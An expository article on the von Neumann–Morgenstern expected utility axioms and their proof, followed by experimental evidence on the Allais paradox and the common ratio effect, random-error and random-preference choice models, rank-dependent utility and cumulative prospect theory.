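# Modelling human preferences over gambles when they break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

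## Lotteries, preference relations and the four axioms

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice between gambles with known probabilities. It describes a person who assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, averages the utilities of each gamble's outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and picks the gamble with the highest average. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern form by proving that such utilities exist exactly when a person's preferences meet four conditions, the vNM axioms. Economists and psychologists have since recorded many choices that appear to violate at least one axiom, though they dispute how much of this is noise. A modeller's remaining options depend on which axiom fails, so this section defines the basic terms and then states each axiom exactly.

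### Lotteries and mixtures

An outcome is a final result the person may get, such as a sum of money, a holiday or a text that an AI system writes. Let X be a finite set of outcomes. A lottery p, or gamble, assigns a probability p(x) to each outcome x in X, and these probabilities add up to 1. A sure outcome is a lottery that assigns probability 1 to a single x.

The mixture αp + (1−α)r is a lottery in which the person plays lottery p with probability α and lottery r otherwise, so each outcome x has probability αp(x) + (1−α)r(x). In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) works through a case with three outcomes, p = (0.7, 0.3, 0), r = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and α = 0.6. The first outcome has probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the whole mixture is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

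The coin toss does not appear in the resulting lottery, however, so the two-stage game and the lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) faced directly are the same mathematical object. Writing lotteries this way therefore assumes, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* makes explicit, that the person cares only about outcomes and can work out the probabilities of a multi-stage gamble. This excludes anyone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw, even before any axiom is imposed.

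### The preference relation

Write p ⪰ q when the person holds p at least as good as q. The preference relation is the set of all pairs (p, q) for which this is true. Strict preference and indifference follow from it:

- p ≻ q (strict preference) means p ⪰ q but not q ⪰ p;
- p ∼ q (indifference) means p ⪰ q and q ⪰ p.

If neither p ⪰ q nor q ⪰ p holds, the person has no ranking of the two, which is different from finding them equally good.

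Whether a preference relation can have gaps depends on what "holds at least as good" means. Many economists identify preference with choice, and a person who must choose always ends up with something, so the relation has no gaps. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may lack such a judgement. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats preference as judgement, and the examples below, which come from that entry, make most sense on that reading.

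### The four axioms

For all lotteries p, q and r:

- Completeness: p ⪰ q or q ⪰ p. The person can compare any two lotteries. Someone who has no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people reach the age of sixty breaks this axiom.
- Transitivity: if p ⪰ q and q ⪰ r, then p ⪰ r. Comparisons chain together. A buyer who prefers car B to car A for its speed, C to B for its safety and A to C for its looks breaks it.
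- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then there are α and β strictly between 0 and 1 with αp + (1−α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1−β)r. A small enough chance of the bad lottery does not spoil the good one, and a small enough chance of the good one does not redeem the bad one. Someone who would accept no risk of death, however tiny, for ten dollars breaks it.
- Independence: for every α above 0 and up to 1, p ⪰ q if and only if αp + (1−α)r ⪰ αq + (1−α)r. If both options contain the same chance of the same third lottery, that shared part makes no difference to the ranking. Someone who takes a sure $2,400 over a slightly riskier gamble, but takes the riskier side once both options lose the same 66 per cent chance of $2,400, breaks it; this is the pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous.

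The continuity example is weaker than it looks, because people who say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars will cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, despite the small risk of death. A stronger counterexample needs an outcome of infinite value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) discusses one such outcome, the eternal life in Pascal's wager, as a violation of this axiom.

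Small changes in the wording of the axioms matter. Suppose independence ran in one direction only, so that p ⪰ q implied the ranking of the mixtures but not the reverse. A person who ranks a guaranteed holiday above everything else, and is indifferent between all chances of it short of certainty, including zero, would satisfy this weakened axiom and the other three. Yet no utility function fits these preferences, because any function that puts the holiday above no holiday also puts a 99 per cent chance of it above a 1 per cent chance.

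The strict preference signs in the continuity axiom matter too. Li, who formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean, prints a version that also covers the case where q is exactly as good as p. In that case, some mixture of p and the worse lottery r would have to be better than p itself, which independence rules out. Only a person indifferent between all lotteries could satisfy Li's axioms.

### The theorem and its proof

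The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is an equivalence. A preference relation satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that for all lotteries p and q

p ⪰ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

The expected utility of p, written U(p), is the sum Σ p(x)u(x). Preferences that rank lotteries by expected utility satisfy all four axioms. They are complete and transitive because the order on numbers is. They satisfy continuity because the expected utility of a mixture changes continuously with its weight α. They satisfy independence because, when two mixtures share the part (1−α)r, the term (1−α)U(r) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels.

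The other direction is harder because we have to find u. The method, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, is to measure each outcome by the chance of something better that the person would accept in its place. In Li's example of three holidays, Paris is best, Rome is in the middle and a remote village is worst.

The person can rank the finitely many outcomes because their preferences are complete and transitive, so there is a best outcome, b, and a worst one, w. If the person is indifferent between b and w, independence implies that they are indifferent between all lotteries, and u = 0 everywhere represents their preferences. Otherwise b ≻ w, and we let m(t) be the lottery that gives b with probability t and w with probability 1−t.

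Independence implies that a higher chance of the best outcome is better. Because b ≻ w, mixing each with w gives m(t) ≻ w for every t above 0. For any smaller chance s, the lottery m(s) is a mixture of m(t) and w. Replacing w in that mixture with the better lottery m(t) gives m(t), so m(t) ≻ m(s) by independence.

Continuity guarantees that some mixture of b and w is exactly as good as x. Take an outcome x strictly between b and w, and let t rise from 0 to 1. The lottery m(t) starts out worse than x and ends up better. Because a higher chance of b is always better, there is only one switch point, t*. Suppose m(t*) were strictly better than x. By continuity, some mixture of m(t*) with w would still be better than x. But that mixture is an m(t) with t below t*, and all of those are worse than x. The same argument, with b in place of w, shows that m(t*) cannot be strictly worse than x. Completeness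 then leaves only indifference, so x ∼ m(t*), and the proof sets u(x) = t*. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. If the person finds Rome as good as a 70 per cent chance of Paris with the village otherwise, Rome gets 0.7.

The last step is to value whole lotteries. We can replace each outcome x in any lottery p with its match m(u(x)). Each replacement swaps one part of a mixture for something equally good, so by independence the person stays indifferent, and by transitivity they are indifferent between p and the final lottery. That lottery contains only b and w, and the chance of b in it is Σ p(x)u(x), so p ∼ m(U(p)). The person therefore ranks p against q as they would rank m(U(p)) against m(U(q)), preferring the one with the higher chance of the best outcome. For example, they are indifferent between an even chance of Rome or the village and a 35 per cent chance of Paris,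 and would prefer a 40 per cent chance of Paris.

Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, give a computer-checked proof that the axioms are both necessary and sufficient.

### Scale and zero point

The values 0 and 1 for the worst and best outcomes were arbitrary. Multiplying u by a positive number and adding a constant leaves every comparison of expected utilities unchanged, and no other change to u does this. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zero points and units, but if one temperature gap is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit. The holiday utilities 0, 0.7 and 1 could equally be 1, 3.8 and 5, since Rome would still lie 70 per cent of the way from the worst outcome to the best.

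Taking square roots of the utilities, by contrast, changes the preferences over gambles that they represent. The order village, Rome, Paris stays the same, but Rome's utility rises to about 0.84, so somebody with these utilities wants an 84 per cent chance of Paris before giving up Rome. The sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore reflect attitudes to risk, which a ranking of outcomes alone does not. They do not show how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. Two people may share the same u even if one finds the village torment and Paris wonderful, while the other finds the outcomes range only from bad to slightly less bad.

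### The probability triangle

With three outcomes, the theorem can be shown in a diagram. Any lottery over the three holidays can be described by the probability h of the worst and the probability v of the best, because the middle one has the remaining probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) plots h on the horizontal axis and v on the vertical axis. The lotteries fill a right-angled triangle, with a certain trip to Rome at the right angle, to the village at the far right and to Paris at the top.

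An indifference curve joins lotteries that the person finds equally good. With u for the utility of the middle outcome,

U = v + u(1 − h − v) = u + (1−u)v − uh.

Hold U fixed and solve for v:

v = (U − u)/(1 − u) + [u/(1 − u)]h.

This is a straight line with slope u/(1−u). Changing U shifts the line up or down without changing its slope, so the indifference curves are parallel straight lines. If Rome has utility 0.7, the slope is 7/3. A person who moves ten percentage points of probability away from Rome and puts three of them on the village needs the other seven on Paris to stay indifferent. A more cautious person has steeper lines, because they need a larger increase in the chance of the best outcome to accept the same increase in the chance of the worst.

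Independence gives the same result without any algebra. If p ∼ q, mixing both with q yields αp + (1−α)q ∼ q, so the straight segment from p to q lies on one indifference curve. Mixing p and q with a third lottery r in the same proportion yields another indifferent pair. The segment between them is the original shrunk towards r, so it has the same direction, and the indifference curves are parallel. Experimenters can test this with two pairs of lotteries in which the second lottery lies in the same direction from the first. An expected-utility maximiser who prefers the first lottery in one pair must prefer the first in the other.

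### The relation without a utility function

The definition of the preference relation does not depend on the axioms. If a person has a strict preference within each pair of three options a, b and c, there are eight possible patterns. Six are rankings, and two are cycles, which are chains of strict preferences that return to their start. In one cycle the person prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and in the other each of these preferences is reversed. A preference relation can describe all eight patterns, but a utility function can reproduce only the six rankings, because no numbers satisfy u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a).

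How much is lost depends on which axiom fails. If independence fails but completeness, transitivity and a slightly stronger form of continuity hold, a continuous function can still score every lottery, but the score is no longer an average over outcomes. If transitivity fails, no score can represent the preferences faithfully. The preference relation still exists in all these cases, so it is more general than u. Philosophers disagree about whether u, where it exists, measures something real in the person, such as strength of desire, or only summarises the preferences, but all sides accept preferences as evidence about u.

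The designer of an AI system that stores a person's preferences must choose a format before collecting any answers. A format with one number per outcome cannot represent answers that break the axioms, so the system will replace them with preferences the person does not have. A record of comparisons can keep those answers.

### Inconsistent answers

All of this assumes that a person has definite preferences that can be inferred from their choices. In experiments, however, people often answer the same question differently, even a short time apart. The data are therefore choice probabilities, where ρ(p, q) is how often a person or group picks p when offered p and q. *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) distinguishes two sources of variation. Members of a group may have different preferences, and a single person may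 choose differently from one time to the next, either by mistake or because they like variety.

One way to model the wavering keeps the preferences fixed and adds random error. The person has a single utility function, but each lottery's expected utility gets a random disturbance at the moment of choice. If the disturbances are independent draws from the same distribution, then

ρ(p, q) = F(U(p) − U(q)),

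where F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2. The person picks the better lottery more than half the time, and errs most when the two are close in value, a pattern that experiments cited in *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* bear out.

In the random-preference model, the utility function itself is random. At each choice the person draws one from some distribution and follows it without error, so ρ(p, q) is the probability of drawing a u under which p has the higher expected utility. The model applies equally well to a group, with each draw representing a different member.

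The two models can predict very different choice frequencies. Suppose a person picks p over q 88 per cent of the time, and an experimenter then mixes each with a common lottery r, so that the mixtures give p or q with probability one quarter and r otherwise. Under random preferences the figure stays at 88 per cent, because every utility function the person might draw ranks the mixtures as it ranks p and q. Under random error the gap in expected utility shrinks to a quarter of its original size while the noise stays the same. With the common logistic form of F, the figure falls to about 62 per cent, even though the underlying preferences satisfy independence.

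Echenique and Tserenjigmid question whether the random-error model, though popular in experimental work, describes an expected-utility maximiser. The model gives each lottery's value its own random error, so the resulting values are almost never averages of the utilities of outcomes, and the person's preference at any given moment violates independence with probability one. The person will sometimes choose a 50 per cent chance of a prize over a 60 per cent chance of the same prize. This never happens under random preferences, provided every utility function in the distribution ranks the prize above nothing.

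Random preferences can produce cyclic choice frequencies even if the person never holds a cyclic preference. Suppose a person draws one of three rankings with equal probability (a, b, c; b, c, a; or c, a, b, each from best to worst). They then pick a over b two times in three, b over c two times in three and c over a two times in three. Fixed preferences with random error cannot produce this cycle, because the option chosen more often is then always the one with the higher utility.

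An observer who knows that all the preferences in the mix are expected-utility preferences can recover their distribution from choice frequencies over a wide enough range of menus. If the model also allows other preferences, the same frequencies may fit more than one distribution, depending on which preferences it allows, according to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026).

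## Independence: the Allais paradox and the common ratio effect

Most of the evidence against independence comes from two sets of questions that Allais proposed as thought experiments in 1953. In each set, a person chooses between a safe option and a riskier one, then chooses again after both options have changed in a way that would not alter an expected-utility maximiser's choice. Many people switch, and economists still disagree about whether they do so because their preferences break the axiom or because they answer with some random error.

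### Allais's gambles

The better-known set has four lotteries over three outcomes:

| Lottery | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The person chooses between A and B, and then between C and D. The common answers are A and D. Suppose some utility function u fits them, and write amounts in millions. Choosing A over B means

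u(1) > 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Subtract 0.89u(1) from both sides:

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Choosing D over C means

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0).

Subtract 0.89u(0) from both sides:

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

This contradicts the inequality we got from the choice of A, so no utility function fits the answers. The derivation holds for any u, so even extreme caution about money cannot explain them.

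To see where independence comes in, let s be a sure million and let t be a 10/11 chance of $5 million. A gives s with probability 0.11 and a million otherwise, while B gives t with probability 0.11 and a million otherwise. C and D are the same two mixtures, except that the remaining 0.89 probability gives nothing instead of a million. Economists call the switch from A to D the common consequence effect because only the consequence shared by both options changes.

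The two answers alone do not break the axiom as written. Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, point out that a computer program checking the two answers for independence would report no violation, because the axiom connects each pair to the choice between s and t, which nobody was asked about. Applying the axiom twice reveals the conflict. If A is better than B, then s is at least as good as t, and so C is at least as good as D, which contradicts the second answer.

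Lim and Strzalecki therefore prefer a condition on differences in probability. Moving from B to A lowers the probability of winning nothing by one percentage point and of winning $5 million by ten, and raises the probability of winning $1 million by eleven. Moving from D to C makes the same change, so an expected-utility maximiser must value both moves equally.

### The common ratio gambles

The standard version of Allais's other set comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who published it in 1979:

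- A: 3,000 for sure; B: an 80 per cent chance of 4,000.
- C: a 25 per cent chance of 3,000; D: a 20 per cent chance of 4,000.

In their experiment, 80 per cent of people chose A over B, and 65 per cent chose D over C. If the same people answered both questions, at least 45 per cent must have chosen both A and D.

Set u(0) = 0, which the free choice of zero point allows. Choosing A means

u(3,000) > 0.80u(4,000).

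Multiply both sides by 0.25:

0.25u(3,000) > 0.20u(4,000).

The left side is the expected utility of C and the right side is that of D, so anyone who prefers A must prefer C. This time a single use of independence is enough, because C and D are A and B, each mixed with a 75 per cent chance of nothing. The "common ratio" in the effect's name is the factor, here one quarter, that multiplies both winning probabilities.

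In the probability triangle, the line from A to B is parallel to the line from C to D in both sets of questions. The two lines are the same length in Allais's million-dollar gambles, but in the common ratio gambles the line from C to D is a quarter as long as the line from A to B. Much of the dispute about random error depends on this difference in length.

### How often the effects appear

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, collected 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a fragile finding. It appeared in 38 experiments, 27 showed no clear effect, and in the other 16, people tended to switch the other way, from B to C. The paradox is likely when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle outcome is close to the highest one, and when the experimenter states each lottery as a plain list of probabilities.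 It tends to reverse when the risky lotteries split their probability equally between the lowest and highest outcomes.

The same three economists later reanalysed 143 common ratio designs, with 14,909 pairs of answers. They found the usual effect in 85 designs, no clear effect in 43 and the reverse in 15. A smaller ratio makes the effect more likely. They estimate that lowering the ratio from one quarter to the one hundredth that Allais first proposed raises the chance that a person picks A and then D by about 13 percentage points. Describing the gambles as plain probabilities instead of in two stages raises it by about 21 points, perhaps because a two-stage description makes the shared chance of winning nothing easier to see. Larger hypothetical prizes strengthen the effect, but larger real prizes weaken it.

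Both surveys rely on gambles that earlier experimenters chose, and most of those resemble the classic ones. In common ratio studies, the sure amount is usually 75 to 100 per cent of the risky option's expected value.

### Random error as an explanation

Under the random-error model of the previous section, the choice probabilities for the common ratio gambles are

ρ(A, B) = F(u(3,000) − 0.80u(4,000)),

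ρ(C, D) = F(0.25[u(3,000) − 0.80u(4,000)]).

The utility gap shrinks but the error does not, so someone who prefers A will choose C less often than A, even though their preference hasn't changed. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, conclude that existing choice data show little about preferences without strong assumptions about the error.

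The direction of this bias depends on what the person prefers. For someone who prefers B, error pulls the frequency of C up towards one half, which looks like the reverse effect. Experimenters have mostly used amounts at which the majority takes A, so error would usually produce the familiar pattern. It would also make the pattern stronger at small ratios, which matches what the survey of 143 designs found.

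This objection applies less to Allais's million-dollar gambles. The gap in expected utility between A and B equals the gap between C and D, so errors of the same size produce the same choice frequencies in both pairs. Lim and Strzalecki use this fact to fix the common ratio test. They replace B with a lottery that offers a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, a 75 per cent chance of 3,000 and otherwise nothing. The gap between this lottery and A is as small as the gap between D and C, so a shrinking gap can no longer explain a difference in choice frequencies. The fix assumes that people make errors of the same size in both pairs, but they may make smaller ones when an option is certain.

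### Asking for valuations instead

McGranaghan and colleagues proposed a different remedy, asking people to name amounts of money. In one task, the person names the sure amount m that is as good to them as an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. In the other, they name the amount m that makes a 25 per cent chance of m as good as a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. An expected-utility maximiser gives the same answer both times, because in each case u(m) = 0.80u(4,000). Someone with a true common ratio preference names a larger amount in the second task, because scaling down the probabilities makes the riskier option more appealing to them.

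In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic difference of this kind. Individuals varied widely, and those whose valuations showed the effect were more likely to show it in their choices. They concluded that noise can generate the common ratio effect in people whose preferences don't produce it.

Whether average valuations are a fair test depends on what the error is added to. If it is added to the amount of money and averages zero, the two averages should agree. Echenique and Tserenjigmid replied in April 2026 that this does not hold when the error is added to utility, unless the person is exactly risk-neutral.

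For example, someone whose utility for money is its square root gets an expected utility of 8 from an 80 per cent chance of $100, so their true valuation of it is $64. If they are equally likely to make an error of +1 or −1 in utility, they name $81 or $49, which averages $65. In the scaled-down task, the same errors give 0.25√m = 2 ± 1, so they name $144 or $16, which averages $80. The averages differ by $15 even though the person's underlying preferences satisfy independence.

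In this example, error creates a false common ratio effect, but the 2024 experiment found no effect. To hide a real one, error would have to work in the opposite direction, for instance by being much larger in the task with the sure amount. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that this is possible. If the original winning probability is above one half, some combination of risk aversion and symmetric errors can yield any pair of positive average valuations. Their proof weakens the null result but does not show that such errors occurred.

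McGranaghan and colleagues also used a test that ignores the size of the difference and counts how often one valuation exceeds the other. Under expected utility, each should be larger half the time. This test avoids the problem with averages, but it works only if the errors in the two answers are jointly symmetric. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that if the errors are correlated in other ways, the fraction can take any value between 0 and 1, even when each error is symmetric on its own.

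### Counting majorities

Echenique and Tserenjigmid return to choices and require stronger evidence than earlier tests, which often looked for any drop in frequency between A and C. Their test requires the majority to change sides, with at least half the choices going to A, at least half to D, and more than half to at least one of them. Symmetric random error can pull one person's choice frequency towards one half but cannot move it past one half. Kahneman and Tversky also described their result in terms of majorities.

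By this standard, 41 per cent of the 143 designs show the common ratio effect and 7 per cent show the reverse. If the test were only whether people chose C less often than A, the share showing the common ratio effect would be 78 per cent. In the choice data from the 2024 experiment, 10 per cent of cases show the common ratio effect by the majority test and 10 per cent show the reverse.

But the argument about crossing one half applies to a single person, and these data come from groups. Suppose two thirds of a group mildly prefer A and C, with a utility gap of 2 between A and B, while one third strongly prefer B and D, with a gap of 12 between B and A. If everyone makes logistic errors, 59 per cent of the group's choices go to A. Scaling by one quarter shrinks the gaps to 0.5 and 3. The larger camp then chooses C only 62 per cent of the time, while the smaller camp almost always chooses D,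 so 57 per cent of all choices go to D. The majority switches even though every person's underlying preferences satisfy independence.

Such a mixture can explain only a limited drop from the share choosing A to the share choosing C. Someone who prefers A chooses C at least half the time, and someone who prefers B chooses C more often than they choose A. Each person therefore chooses C at least half as often as they choose A, and the same holds for the group. Kahneman and Tversky's figures fall slightly outside this limit, since 80 per cent chose A and only 35 per cent, rather than at least 40, chose C, though sampling error could account for a gap that small.

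McGranaghan and colleagues allow more general errors. Under their criterion, each person prefers either A and C or B and D, and picks the preferred option in each pair at least half the time. Most of the 143 designs are consistent with this. Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that the criterion is so permissive that almost any data would satisfy it. They simulated choices by a person who follows prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, in which people distort probabilities. In 10,000 simulations, the permissive criterion rejected expected utility 3 times, while the majority test rejected it 9,727 times. Satisfying the permissive criterion therefore doesn't show that people follow expected utility.

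The low rate in the 2024 data may partly reflect the gambles used, which covered a wider range than usual. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated another person with distorted probabilities and tried 3,645 combinations of prizes, probabilities and ratios. The simulated person switched from A to D in only 383 of them (10.5 per cent), and in all of these the sure amount was within 20 per cent of the risky option's expected value. If the sure amount is far too high or far too low, nobody has a reason to switch. However, the simulated person never switched from B to C, so the simulation does not explain why the reverse effect is equally common in the 2024 data.

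### Gambles away from the classic ones

A larger experiment by the same team tests whether the choice of gambles matters. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, asked 2,102 people about 20 combinations of probability and ratio, with both valuations and choices. Each combination links the two effects through three questions, such as these:

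- AB: $27 for sure, or a 90 per cent chance of $35.
- AB′: $27 for sure, or a 9 per cent chance of $35 with a 90 per cent chance of $27.
- CD: a 10 per cent chance of $27, or a 9 per cent chance of $35.

AB and CD form a common ratio problem, while AB′ and CD form a problem of Allais's type. AB′ differs from AB only in replacing the risky option B with B′, a mixture of B and the sure $27. Under independence, anyone who prefers the $27 to B also prefers it to B′.

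Average valuations showed both the common ratio effect and the Allais effect near the classic values, where the winning probability is high and the ratio is small. The common ratio preference weakened as the ratio rose and vanished at the two largest ratios. The Allais effect shrank as the winning probability fell, then reversed strongly. Across much of the range, people also liked mixtures, taking more risk when the risky option was partly a sure payment. Average choices showed the same patterns with more noise.

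These results revise the 2024 findings, because average valuations now show a common ratio preference when the ratio is small. The reverse Allais effect also counts against expected utility, since an expected-utility maximiser would show neither the Allais effect nor its reverse. The utility gap in AB′ equals the gap in CD, so additive error of constant size cannot create the reversal in the choice data. Valuations remain open to the objections about curvature, but their agreement with choices makes it harder to attribute the results to either method alone. The broader range of gambles therefore supports a violation of independence but weakens the claim that the violation always takes Allais's form.

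### Repeated choices and response times

Group data cannot show directly that any one person's preferences reverse. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues addressed this in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* (2024). They had 115 students in Zurich make each of 18 choices 11 times, and timed their answers. One of the 198 choices, drawn at random, was played for money. Every participant contradicted themselves at least once in the choices used to study the two effects.

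The method relies on the regularity that people decide faster when one option seems much better. Let S be the safe option and R the risky one. At each repetition, suppose the person feels a momentary gap in value, equal to the true utility difference plus an error that averages zero. The larger the gap, the faster they answer. The researchers conclude that the person prefers S if, for every time t,

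p(S)F_S(t) ≥ p(R)F_R(t),

with strict inequality for some t. Here p(S) is the share of repetitions on which the person chose S, and F_S(t) is the fraction of those choices made within t seconds; p(R) and F_R(t) are the same for R.

Choices made within t seconds are those in which the gap exceeded some size. If S leads at every t, then gaps above any given size favour S at least as often as R, so the average gap favours S. Because the error averages zero, the true utility difference also favours S.

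This conclusion requires more than a simple majority of choices for S. Lopsided error could push a person slightly towards S most of the time and strongly towards R now and then, so most choices would go to S even if R had the higher utility. But the choices of R would be fast, so R would outnumber S among the fastest choices and the condition would fail.

The condition identified a preference in 89 per cent of cases. Across the three sets of gambles, between 9 and 14 per cent of people with an identified preference in both common ratio pairs preferred the riskier option when the alternative was certain. Between 52 and 65 per cent preferred it when the experimenters scaled down the probabilities. The differences between these figures within each set imply that at least 52, 54 and 37 per cent of these people reversed their preference in the familiar direction, from the safer option to the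 riskier one.

The evidence for the Allais effect is weaker. The share preferring the riskier option rose from 37 to 52 per cent in one set and from 34 to 53 per cent in another, but did not change significantly in the third.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues say the method does not depend on assumptions about the shape of the noise. It still requires that error average zero in each pair and that speed reflect the size of the gap. If either assumption fails, noise could again produce an apparent reversal. Their data also cast doubt on the valuation test's assumption that errors are symmetric. Symmetric errors would make the condition hold every time, but it failed in about a tenth of cases here and in 23 to 43 per cent of cases in three other datasets.

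The participants were students, and the gambles resembled the classic ones. One set, for example, offered a choice between 16 Swiss francs for sure and an 80 per cent chance of 21. The experiment is good evidence that many individuals break independence when choosing between such gambles, but it provides little evidence of how often they would do so elsewhere.

### One person's relation and a group's average

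Few members of a group may share its average preference, even when that average is clear. In the 2026 valuation data, a person can show the common ratio effect, its reverse or neither, and likewise for the Allais effect and the liking for mixtures, which makes 27 possible patterns. The most common pattern matched the average across much of the range but accounted for only 15 per cent of observations. McGranaghan and colleagues estimate that about half the variation in valuations reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise.

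Averages can also hide violations. If as many people switch from A to D as from B to C, the share choosing A equals the share choosing C, even though everyone who switches violates independence. A utility function fitted to the average would then look adequate but misdescribe everyone who switches.

More data does not solve this if the questions are poorly chosen. Lim and Strzalecki prove that when an experimenter draws prizes at random from a continuous range, then with probability one, any set of answers fits some utility function. Each new gamble brings new prizes, whose utilities can be set to match the answer. Choices13k, the largest collection of choices between pairs of lotteries, follows this kind of design. Although its prizes are rounded, Lim and Strzalecki found that no answers to its questions could have violated expected utility. To find out whether one person's preferences satisfy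 independence, an experimenter has to give that person matched pairs such as Allais's and repeat them often enough to separate preference from error.

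## Scores that are not linear in probability

A person whose preferences break independence may still satisfy the other three axioms. If they do, and continuity holds in its slightly stronger form, each lottery p still has a score V(p), but the score is not the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. An expected-utility modeller who knows the utilities of Paris, Rome and the village can calculate the score of every lottery over them. Without independence, the scores of the three sure trips do not determine the scores of the mixtures, and V could be almost any continuous function on the probability triangle. To predict new choices from old ones, a modeller must restrict V in some other way. The best-known restriction keeps the weighted sum but replaces the probabilities with decision weights.

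### Why the weights attach to ranks

The simplest approach scores a gamble by multiplying the value of each prize by w(p) and adding the results, where p is the prize's probability and w is an increasing function that exaggerates small probabilities. Suppose w(0.10) = 0.186, which is a realistic value, and for simplicity that the person values money at its face amount. A gamble has ten equally likely prizes of $90, $91 and so on up to $99. Each prize gets a weight of 0.186, so the weights add up to 1.86 and the gamble scores 176. A sure $100 scores only 100, so the person would choose the gamble even though all its prizes are below $100.

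One lottery dominates another if, for every outcome x, it offers at least as high a chance of an outcome at least as good as x. The sure $100 dominates the ten-prize gamble, and few theorists want a model in which people knowingly choose a dominated option. *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility* (Diecidue and Wakker, 2001) treats implausible violations of dominance as a mathematical defect in a decision model.

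A dominated gamble can still score higher after the weights are divided by their total so that they add up to 1, because splitting a prize into several similar ones increases its weight. For example, one gamble gives an even chance of $100, and another gives a 10 per cent chance of each of five prizes from $95 to $99. Both otherwise pay nothing. Since w(0.50) is about 0.42, the five prizes together get 69 per cent of the rescaled weight, while the single $100 prize gets 50 per cent, so the second gamble scores higher even though the first dominates it.

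*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) weights each probability separately and assumes that people discard visibly dominated options before scoring the rest. This prevents the bad choice but can break transitivity. In the example, the ten-prize gamble scores 176, an 80 per cent chance of $200 scores 121 and the sure $100 scores 100. The person therefore prefers the ten prizes to the chance of $200, and the chance of $200 to the sure $100. But they also prefer the sure $100 to the ten prizes, because they discard the dominated gamble. These preferences form a cycle, so no single number per lottery can represent them.

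Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, solved the problem with what economists now call rank-dependent utility. Order the outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The score is

V(p) = Σ πᵢu(xᵢ), where πᵢ = w(pᵢ + … + pₙ) − w(pᵢ₊₁ + … + pₙ).

Here w is an increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The weight πᵢ is the transformed chance of getting xᵢ or better, minus the transformed chance of getting something strictly better. For the best outcome, the weight is w(pₙ). The weights add up to w(1) = 1, so the ten-prize gamble now scores between 90 and 99.

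Rearranging the sum shows that dominance holds in general:

V(p) = u(x₁) + Σ [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)] w(pᵢ + … + pₙ), with the sum running from i = 2 to n.

A dominating lottery has at least as high a chance of xᵢ or better as the lottery it dominates, for every i. Since w is increasing and no gap in utility is negative, every term in its score is at least as large. If w(q) = q, the formula reduces to expected utility.

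Under this formula, two outcomes with the same probability can get different weights. With the function that Tversky and Kahneman later estimated for gains, three equally likely outcomes get weights of about 0.34 for the best, 0.18 for the middle and 0.49 for the worst. The person overweights an unlikely outcome if it is extreme, but not merely because it is unlikely.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the part of independence that survives as a condition on comparing two lotteries, under which the person can ignore any x for which the chance of getting x or worse is the same in both. Allais's gambles do not test this condition, because the gambles within each pair (A and B, C and D) differ both in the chance of nothing and in the chance of $1 million or less. Quiggin's original axioms raised mathematical questions, which *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility* (Quiggin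 and Wakker, 1994) settled with a minor change to the axioms.

### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, combined Quiggin's rank-based weights with two ideas from their 1979 theory: people value changes from a reference point instead of final wealth, and losses matter more to them than equal gains. With the reference point at 0, the value of an amount x is

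v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

Exponents below 1 make each extra dollar matter less the further it is from the reference point. A λ above 1 makes losses matter more than gains of the same size.

The weighting function for gains is

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and w⁻, the function for losses, has the same form with δ in place of γ. Gains get their weights from the best outcome down, as in rank-dependent utility. Losses get theirs from the worst outcome up, so the weight of a loss is w⁻ of the chance of something at least as bad, minus w⁻ of the chance of something strictly worse. The score of a lottery is the weighted sum of v over gains and losses together.

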